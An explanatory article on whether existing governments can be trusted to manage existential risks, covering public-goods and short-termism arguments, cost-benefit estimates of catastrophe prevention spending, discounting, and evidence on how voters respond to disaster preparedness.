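# Can existing governments be trusted to manage existential risks from transformative technologies?

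## What is the case against trusting governments with existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments hold most of the powers that affect these risks. They command the arsenals, license or forbid dangerous research, pay for much of it, and sign the treaties. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and social scientists have argued that governments as they now exist will not use those powers well enough. Their case draws on older work in economics and political science about why politicians neglect the future.

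### Terms

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by Oxford researchers with funding from the Finnish foreign ministry, gives the example of survivors who cannot rebuild society. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia is a clear example of an existential risk. In one climate model that the report cites, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four or five years. Bostrom does not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole would recover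 from it. The exact boundaries of the concept are still disputed, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the rival definitions, but the case against governments does not depend on which one is used.

A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or destroy it. Nuclear weapons qualify because of their power to destroy. The standard comes from writing about AI, such as Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, which compares the change AI could bring with the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) placed even mass surveillance well below this standard, though surveillance could permanently change how far authoritarian governments can suppress dissent.

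A public good, such as clean air, is a benefit that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. People enjoy it whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay for it, which economists call free riding.

Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, borrows the term "policy investment" from the political scientist Alan Jacobs to describe a policy that imposes costs on society now in return for larger benefits later. Preschool education is an example. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, cites an estimate that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children returns $12.20 in long-run social gains, after discounting those gains at 5 per cent a year. Political short-termism is the tendency of political decisions to favour near-term net benefits over larger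 long-term ones. González-Ricoy gives the example of a former director of Spain's budget office who defended cuts to research by saying that research was not profitable in the short term.

Finally, regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. For example, an aviation regulator might relax its safety checks to please the airlines, perhaps after years of lobbying.

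### The argument in steps

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Preventing existential risk takes costly action now, and the benefits fall mostly later, partly on foreigners and on people not yet born.
2. Officials answer to living voters and to organised interests.
3. So governments systematically do too little to prevent existential risk.
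4. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from the error.
5. So existing governments are not trustworthy managers of existential risk.

The first premise is that reducing existential risk is a global public good. The Global Priorities Project points out that a country that reduces such a risk bears the full cost but receives a small portion of the benefit. Suppose a safety programme would cost one country $10 billion and spare the world $100 billion in expected losses. If the country has 4 per cent of the world's population and receives the same share of the benefit, it gets back $4 billion. Acting alone would therefore lose it $6 billion, even though the world would gain $90 billion. In general, a self-interested country that receives a share *s* of a total benefit *B* will pay a cost *c* only if *sB* > *c*, whereas the programme is worthwhile for the world whenever *B* > *c*.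 A state can close this gap within its borders by taxing everyone, but nobody can do the same between countries because international agreements bind only the states that consent to them.

A similar problem arises between generations, because the living save money by doing nothing while later generations bear the danger. Low yearly odds strengthen the temptation to do nothing. A catastrophe with a 0.1 per cent chance of striking in any one year has about a 0.4 per cent chance of striking during a four-year term of office, and nearly a 10 per cent chance over a century, so a government that ignores the risk will very probably not face the catastrophe while in office. Still, this argument is easy to overstate, since an engineered pandemic would kill people alive when it breaks out, including voters. The benefits of prevention fall *mostly* on others only if one gives weight to the very large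 number of people who might live later.

Those later people have no part in politics. The political theorist Simon Caney (2019), in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." Caney argues that two of the best reasons for preferring democracy are that people can tell their government how its policies affect them and can hold it to account. People who do not yet exist can do neither. This gives politicians an incentive to neglect them, and some have been open about it. Asked in 1981 about the long-term funding of Social Security, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly said he saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010".

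*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of how public agencies judge hazardous experiments, quotes the jurist Richard Posner, who expected politicians with limited terms to heavily discount unlikely disasters because failing to take precautions poses so little risk to their careers. The study argues that public pressure won't solve this either, since ordinary citizens share experts' cognitive biases, usually in a stronger form, and seldom engage with exotic risks. Organised interests do engage, but they oppose policies that would impose short-term costs on them. Ogami's review gives the standard example of fossil-fuel companies resisting climate legislation.

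Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with epidemics, industrial accidents and droughts by living through many of them, and that the institutions that manage such hazards grew out of that experience. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Society would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before any disaster had shown that the money was well spent. In *Political Institutions for the Future*, Caney adds a problem specific to technology, which he takes from David Collingridge. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee the need to change it, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

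### Why officials might do too little

The incentives in the first two premises are only part of how political theorists explain short-termism. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill sort its causes into epistemic, motivational and institutional ones. They credit this scheme to Caney and to González-Ricoy and Gosseries's *Designing institutions for future generations* (2016).

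Epistemic causes, the limits on what officials know, would lead even an official who cared a great deal about the future to neglect it. Some of this neglect is rational, because a policy that nobody can say will work in forty years has a lower expected value than one with visible results next year. But people also neglect the future irrationally, responding more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends and reasoning from the recent past because it is easy to observe. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers facing the new coronavirus may have assumed that it resembled the earlier coronaviruses that caused SARS and MERS, instead of forecasting from its own rates of spread and death.

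Extinction risk may add to rational neglect. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the chance of extinction makes a society more impatient, since a long-term investment is worthwhile only if somebody is alive to benefit from it. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the next fifty years, so a benefit due at the end of them loses two-fifths of its expected value before any other discounting. A greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to invest in reducing it. This result is theoretical, and only evidence about real budgets could show that any society has neglected extinction risk for this reason.

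Motivational causes lie in what people want, so they would mislead even the well informed. Officials favour themselves, their friends and their communities, all of whom are alive now. They may also have a pure time preference, meaning that they prefer benefits that come sooner simply because they come sooner. John and MacAskill report broad agreement that political actors have such a preference, but little agreement about how strong it is. However, González-Ricoy describes research by Shane Frederick in which people appeared to value future lives less than present ones, largely because they doubted that the future people would exist or that the investment would reach them. When Frederick controlled for that uncertainty, the difference disappeared. If the finding holds more widely, some apparent indifference to the future is doubt about it, and better information could reduce that doubt.

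Institutional causes leave informed, well-meaning officials without the means to act, or reward them for doing something else. The example writers discuss most is elections, which give politicians who need votes soon a reason to choose visible benefits and defer costs. Budget rules can have a similar effect when they count costs and savings over only a few years, and so can each government's freedom to undo the last one's work. Caney mentions Barack Obama's executive orders on climate change, which his successor could reverse. Other governments know this can happen, so they have less reason to match a promise that may lapse within a few years.

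These categories overlap. John and MacAskill class the incentive to seek re-election as institutional, whereas González-Ricoy puts the desire to stay in office under motivation. Caney lists fourteen drivers and groups them under ignorance, institutions and human nature. Sorting the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a better forecast does not help an official who already knows the danger but fears losing the next election.

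*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a much stronger version of the charge. It considers a world around 2049 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper argues that institutions that focus on whatever draws the most attention neglect their own capacity to deliberate and hand more decisions to AI, until people can no longer contest the outcome. Short-termism would then cause an existential catastrophe as well as hinder efforts to prevent one. The paper calls this a rational equilibrium, not a malfunction, and recommends protected budgets for prevention and deliberately slow decisions. Its claim that this loss of human control becomes irreversible is a projection about institutions that do not yet exist.

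### Which steps depend on evidence

The first three premises are largely empirical. Economic theory predicts that countries will free ride on a global public good, but they do not always do so, and the Global Priorities Project itself cites the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer as an exception. Officials in electoral democracies answer to living voters almost by definition, but how much this affects their decisions is a separate question. González-Ricoy observes that democracies differ greatly in how much debt they run up, how much they spend on education and how well they preserve their forests. Since all of them hold elections, elections alone cannot explain the differences. Ogami reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies and found mixed evidence on whether an approaching election discourages policy investment, and little substantive evidence for some familiar accounts of short-termism.

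The phrase "too little" in the third premise also needs a standard, and Caney offers two. Short-termism is harmful when it serves living people's own interests inefficiently or when it violates duties to later generations. Favouring the present can otherwise be defensible. González-Ricoy notes that passing some financial burdens on to future people may be fair if they will be richer than we are. That defence is hard to extend to extinction, because it depends on there being future people.

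The fourth premise is true almost by definition, since an existential catastrophe is permanent. Whether people can learn enough from near misses and smaller disasters is still an open question. Bostrom accepts that they sometimes can, since impacts by smaller meteors help scientists quantify the danger from large ones, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no precedent. The conclusion is a judgement that depends on what one expects of a trustworthy government.

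### What trust could mean

Trusting a government with existential risk could mean expecting it to notice the danger, act on it, or refrain from creating it. A government may do well at one of these and badly at another.

Some dangers escape notice for decades. Industry adopted chlorofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, in the early twentieth century to replace highly dangerous gases. Scientists discovered only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons eroded the ozone layer, so nobody could have acted on that knowledge earlier. Governments did know about climate change, but they did not do enough about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, yet Caney reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 2.2 per cent a year in the first decade of this century, compared with 1.3 per cent a year between 1970 and 2000. Governments can also fail to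 act when a danger is imminent. In *Representing future generations*, a talk from the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, John complained that many political actors were failing to look even ten days ahead.

Governments can also be blamed for creating existential risks. Bostrom calls the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, and he considers the later build-up of American and Soviet arsenals a much greater one. Both were state projects, but short-termism explains little of why states pursued them, so critics also need to point to other causes, such as military rivalry.

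Making governments more capable could also make them more dangerous. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against Bostrom's later proposal to empower a global government because it would probably increase existential risk. The Global Priorities Project lists a lasting worldwide totalitarian state among the existential risks, and a strong world government might turn into one.

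Trust can also be absolute or comparative. Absolute trust is the belief that governments will keep the risk below an acceptable level. That level has to be very low, because even a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent adds up to about 1 per cent over a century, which reasonable people could refuse to accept. Comparative trust is the belief that governments will manage the risk better than the alternatives, such as companies, scientists, international bodies or no manager at all. Caney makes a similar distinction when he judges political reforms, asking both whether a reform is better than doing nothing and whether it is better than the competing proposals.

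If the five steps are sound, they are reasons not to trust governments absolutely. They do not establish that anyone else should take over, because private bodies also free ride and lack knowledge of the future, and Bostrom expects markets to undersupply protection from existential risk. John and MacAskill criticize short-sighted politics but still call governments "our best means of solving large-scale coordination problems", and the reforms they propose, from research institutes to a legislative chamber for future generations, would all operate within the state.

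## Do governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe by their own standards?

Governments can be judged on existential risk by the standard they already apply to smaller dangers, cost-benefit analysis. This method puts a money value on a policy's benefits, including the deaths it prevents, and compares that value with the policy's costs. Since 1981, American presidents have required federal agencies to do this for major regulations, such as limits on power plant emissions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the global risk researchers Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing these catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter at all.

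### How agencies price a small risk of death

Agencies look at what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. American agencies infer it mainly from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a current figure of $14.2 million.

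The benefit of a safety programme is then:

population × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's risk of death

If a programme lowers the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points for each of 340 million people, it prevents 34,000 deaths in expectation. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $340 billion. If the danger is a tenth as large as analysts thought, and the programme removes the same proportion of it, the benefit falls to $34 billion. At a cost of $100 billion, the programme would pass the cost-benefit test on the first estimate and fail it on the second.

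### The $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers. They take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the existential risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. Ord also puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. The chance of escaping all three is about 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century and 1.85 per cent in a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

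The proposed programme includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, and a network to check wastewater for new pathogens. It also includes nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety and governance. The listed items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to a ceiling of $400 billion. They expect the programme to lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

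That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the transportation department used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the deaths would occur in the future, that sum is discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost.

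These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million and a yearly discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion. The table compares both versions with the results if the risk were a tenth as large and the programme removed the same proportion of it.

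| Assumptions | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, with a tenth of the risk | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| Preferred | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| Preferred, with a tenth of the risk | $805 billion | $2 |

### Which inputs carry the result

The value of a statistical life is the most reliable input. Analysts usually measure it for changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000, and the programme would lower each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far outside that range. Valuing years of healthy life instead would make more difference. Health analysts often ask whether a treatment costs less than $50,000 for each added year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year the cautious estimate of the benefit would be $412 billion, just above the programme's cost. At $50,000 it would be about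 half that, well below the cost. They reply that the $50,000 threshold dates from the 1990s and never had much of a rationale.

The estimated reduction in risk is much less well supported. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This may be the low bar they say it is, but they do not derive the figure from the effects of the individual measures. The margin for error is small, because on the cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points.

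Ord raises a related objection in an online discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He argues that cost-benefit analysis should test each part of a programme, and that if the whole barely passes on average, some parts probably fail. Some measures also weaken the case for others. In Shulman and Thornley's own example, safer laboratory research and better detection of new pathogens would each, if adopted alone, cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.5 per cent. Once one is in place, the other removes only a further 0.25 percentage points. Thornley replies that the calculation was conservative and that each measure might pass on its own under more reasonable assumptions.

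The objection matters most for the biological measures, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in listed costs. AI is the largest risk on Ord's estimates, but AI safety and governance get only $10 billion. There is also a case for the biological measures that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, the measures need to prevent a fifth of them. Shulman and Thornley think this would be easy, but again give no detailed argument.

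### Discounting

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future costs and benefits. They do this because people prefer to have good things sooner and because money can earn a return. A dollar invested at 7 per cent grows to about two dollars in ten years, so a benefit of two dollars in ten years is worth about one dollar now. The table shows the present value of a $1 million benefit at three rates that the US government has used.

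| Years until the benefit | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820,000 | $744,000 | $508,000 |
| 100 | $138,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 |
| 200 | $19,000 | $2,700 | $1.33 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 per cent raises the present value of averting a danger within the next decade by less than half, but it multiplies the value of benefits to people living a century from now by 45. At 7 per cent, counting everyone alive in 200 years would add almost nothing to the total. Shulman and Thornley can therefore use the highest official rate and still find that prevention is worth funding, while an argument that relied on benefits to distant generations would fail at that rate.

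Official discount rates change with the government. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies were to use both 3 and 7 per cent. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with 2 per cent and, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, let the rate fall gradually to 1.1 per cent for effects in the 2160s. President Trump then ordered a return to the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, now uses 7 per cent to track the cost of new rules. Under its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million in 2024 terms if it begins in 2025, and as $163 million if it begins in 2027.

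### Who pays for a global safeguard

Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so they would be about the same share of the people a global safeguard saves, even if their government paid for all of it. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 200,000 of them American. The $400 billion therefore comes to $80,000 per life saved, or about $2.2 million if only American lives are counted, which is still well below what American agencies will spend to prevent a death.

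If the estimates are right, the United States would gain from this programme even if no other country contributed, so free riding does not by itself explain why the country has not funded it. Shulman and Thornley point to domestic incentives. A safer world is in most people's interest, but whoever campaigns for it spends much of the time and money required and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians win little favour by preparing for dangers that few voters know about.

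Free riding does limit what other countries will do. Ord points out that Britain has about a fifth of the American population and that its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefit to Britain is about a twenty-fifth as large. On the cautious assumptions, Britain would get about $26 billion in benefits for spending $400 billion, and even on the preferred assumptions it would fall slightly short of breaking even. Thornley answers that such countries could share the cost. Sharing would also make some more expensive projects worthwhile. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Ord accepts this in principle but notes that countries often fail to reach agreements that would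 benefit all of them.

### What governments have spent

The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley judge much of it poorly suited to the most extreme threats. The biological part of their programme would cost about $30 billion a year. The Biden administration's budget for 2023 came closer to that, requesting $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. But Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and another act that year included only about $2 billion in new money.

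Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They draw on an estimate from 2020, so the figure probably understates spending today. They propose spending up to $1 billion a year. Even if spending had grown tenfold since 2020, it would still be far below the amounts some economists think are justified.

The economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk if it cares only about people now alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with a rule of thumb. If *s* is the share of income spent on prevention, the best choice satisfies

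*s* / (1 − *s*) = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

The last term is about 180, because a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent, and spending 1 per cent more on prevention lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, which is the share of national income that should go to prevention. In the United States, that would be more than $500 billion a year. In the full model, where spending is more effective, the best share is 15.8 per cent.

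Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a figure of similar size by a different method. They find that even at a risk of about 1 per cent, near the bottom of experts' estimates, a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. However, they assume that the payment removes the danger completely, which no government can ensure, so their figure is better read as an upper limit on spending than as a recommended budget.

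### Are the risk estimates too speculative?

No global catastrophe of this kind has occurred, so nobody can calculate its frequency. Forecasters use near misses, trends and judgement instead, and their answers vary. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Ord, whose estimates the calculation relies on, warns that cost-benefit analysts usually disapprove of letting guesswork decide a large expense.

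Thornley replies that an estimate can be speculative and still unbiased, in which case it is as likely to be too low as too high. That is correct, but the absence of bias is hard to establish when many of the estimates come from people who chose to study these dangers because they thought them serious. The size of a possible error matters as well as its direction. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent and Jones's other starting values stay the same, because even the first dollar spent then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

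Officials might distrust this method because, taken to an extreme, it lets anyone who can imagine a way for the world to end make a claim on the budget. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, multiplies a value of $5 million per life by a world population of 6.8 billion. The loss is $34 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster counts as a cost of $34 million. There is much more evidence for the dangers in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Nuclear arsenals exist, laboratories have leaked pathogens, and the estimated risks are whole percentage points per century.

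Regulators face a milder form of the same problem with air pollution. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone. The agency said its old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). Robinson argues in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out an uncertain benefit treats it as zero, which may be the least plausible value. The agency had expected one soot standard to cost about $590 million in 2032 and produce more than $22 billion in benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also argues that the decision breaks with the agency's own guidelines.

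Robinson's reply applies only partly to catastrophes. Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave a danger out of the calculation, since officials learn more from a range of estimates than from no estimate. But scientists have measured the harm from soot closely enough to rule out the possibility that reducing it has almost no benefit, and nobody can yet rule that out for spending on AI safety. The case for funding the cheapest measures, and research into how well they work, is therefore stronger than the case for any particular level of total spending.

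### The dispute over longtermism

Many people who worry about existential risk are longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) describes longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks people face today. The best-known longtermist argument for preventing extinction is that a vast number of people could live in the future, that their lives would probably be good, and that a world with more good lives is better. Shulman and Thornley object that if losing the future would be such an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worth a minuscule reduction in the risk. A government that followed the argument might fill underground colonies with people trained to rebuild civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because voters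 would not keep that government in office.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord rejects the charge. He argues that one can value all generations equally and still limit the sacrifices a government may force on people, just as one can value foreigners equally without asking a country to impoverish itself for them. On other moral views, extinction is wrong even if future lives aren't counted, for example because it would break a partnership between generations that goes back thousands of years. His long-term target for spending on existential risk, perhaps 1 per cent of world output, is far from ruinous. He also objects to the word "unacceptable", because elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as some did in ending slavery. He thinks the real obstacle to an extreme policy is that it would be infeasible.

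Thornley answers that the paper criticizes only the best-known argument. He accepts that other longtermist arguments avoid overshooting, but says that a government cannot use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each billion dollars spent, as it can with cost-benefit analysis. He also maintains that imposing heavy burdens far beyond what citizens would willingly pay is wrong as well as impractical, though he agrees with Ord that a small, inefficient safety policy is not undemocratic.

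The proposal still includes some longtermist spending, because citizens may be willing to pay something to help future people. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans gave an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild. They claim that this, together with the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, since the most effective measures are also good value for people alive today. Ord doubts that the difference is so small, especially outside the United States. He adds that cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many of the voters it would benefit. Thornley agrees that campaigners may give other reasons, provided the policies they ask for would pass the cost-benefit test.

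## Do voters punish politicians who prepare for disasters?

Governments have done so little about extinction risks that nobody can yet test whether preparing for them wins or loses votes. Floods, storms and earthquakes provide better evidence because American governments have spent money for decades both on preparing for these disasters and on helping people afterwards. Researchers can compare each kind of spending with election results. When they ask people which kind they prefer, the answers do not match how people vote.

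### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

The best-known evidence is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control.

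Healy and Malhotra estimated how each kind of spending, over the three years before an election, affected the vote for the president's party in a county. In simplified form, their model is:

vote share = *a* × relief + *b* × preparedness + *c* × damage + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country in one election, such as economic growth. The model uses the logarithm of spending, so each extra dollar per person counts for less than the one before.

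The estimated effect of relief spending on the vote, *a*, is 0.45. The estimate for preparedness spending, *b*, is −0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. A shortage of data doesn't explain why preparedness won no votes, because the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for *b* is about 0.07, less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

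Preparedness did not clearly lose votes either, which is evidence that voters are indifferent to it rather than that they punish it. But the method could miss a punishment, because taxpayers across the country pay for a flood barrier in one county, and the year effect removes any change in votes that all counties share. For the same reason, it would miss votes gained nationwide by a programme that protected everyone equally, as protection from an existential risk would.

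There is some evidence that voters punish politicians for supporting regulation. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* summarizes research finding that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts. This shift occurred mainly among members with safe seats and was associated with a loss of votes at later elections. Climate policy divides the parties much more than flood barriers do, so this may be weak evidence about other kinds of prevention.

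### How a dollar of preparedness saves fifteen

How much voters' indifference to preparedness matters depends on how much damage preparedness prevents. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. They found that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending reduced damage by 0.105 per cent. That increase would cost $6.7 million and prevent $49.4 million of damage in an average cycle, a saving of $7.37 per dollar within a single cycle.

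A flood barrier goes on working after that, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effect each year and that money earns 4 per cent interest. Together these make the benefit in each four-year cycle worth 1/1.48 of the benefit in the one before. The total is:

$7.37 × (1/1.48 + 1/1.48² + 1/1.48³ + …) = $7.37 / 0.48 ≈ $15

The $15 figure is a rough estimate. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 per cent alone means the true value could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project may do less good. Even so, a return of $3 would justify spending more. At a return of $15, spending an extra dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and produced a net gain of about $4 billion.

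### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that election results do not reveal what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Because they drew respondents from an online panel instead of a random sample, they weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, income and party.

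Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said the government should prioritize prevention, while 20 per cent chose relief. In separate questions, which warned that spending much more might require a tax increase, 29 per cent wanted "much more" spending on prevention and 22 per cent wanted much more on relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The preference held when respondents were given arguments for relief, including the argument that officials can more easily misspend money on prevention. It also held after the pandemic emergency ended, although the share wanting more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys.

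Support looks weaker when people have to divide a fixed sum. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, and few wanted to abandon relief. That median is less than half, as Bechtel and Mannino stress, but it is also far more than governments spend, as Gilens and colleagues stress. Between 1985 and 2010, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 per cent of the total.

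### Would they vote for it?

Gilens and colleagues also asked their respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election. Half were to suppose that they had voted for the governor last time, and half that they had not. Each respondent then considered four possible records. In some, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for increased spending, while in the rest the governor had not increased spending, in order to avoid those measures. The table shows the average willingness to re-elect the governor, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

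| Type of spending | Governor increased it | Governor did not increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Relief | 0.48 | 0.45 |

In the survey, increasing prevention spending helped the governor about three times as much as increasing relief spending. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that voters punish preparation, because the survey question included taxes, which the county comparison leaves out. But the governor had no opponent to call the spending wasteful, and respondents had nothing else to judge the governor by. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials they are wrong to expect a backlash as long as they explain why the spending is needed and it is bipartisan and not wasteful, but those conditions are hard to meet in a contested election.

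Referendums come closer to a real choice. Gilens and colleagues found eleven measures on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved nine, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums. The largest was a $4 billion bond for Californian levees and flood control in 2006. It won 64 per cent of the vote, close to the 60 per cent support in a poll about two weeks earlier.

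Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other spending, since two more defeats would have lowered the pass rate to 64 per cent. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot and when. The results do show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that they later reward the politicians who asked.

### Does living through a disaster change minds?

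Bechtel and Mannino did not find that people who had suffered a disaster were keener on preparing for the next one, whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by records of injuries and damage in their counties. They did find that more patient people favoured preparedness more.

Telling people about the benefits of preparation had a modest effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. Respondents who weren't told this gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million of the $100 million. Those who were told gave it $5.25 million more on average, but still gave about half the money to relief.

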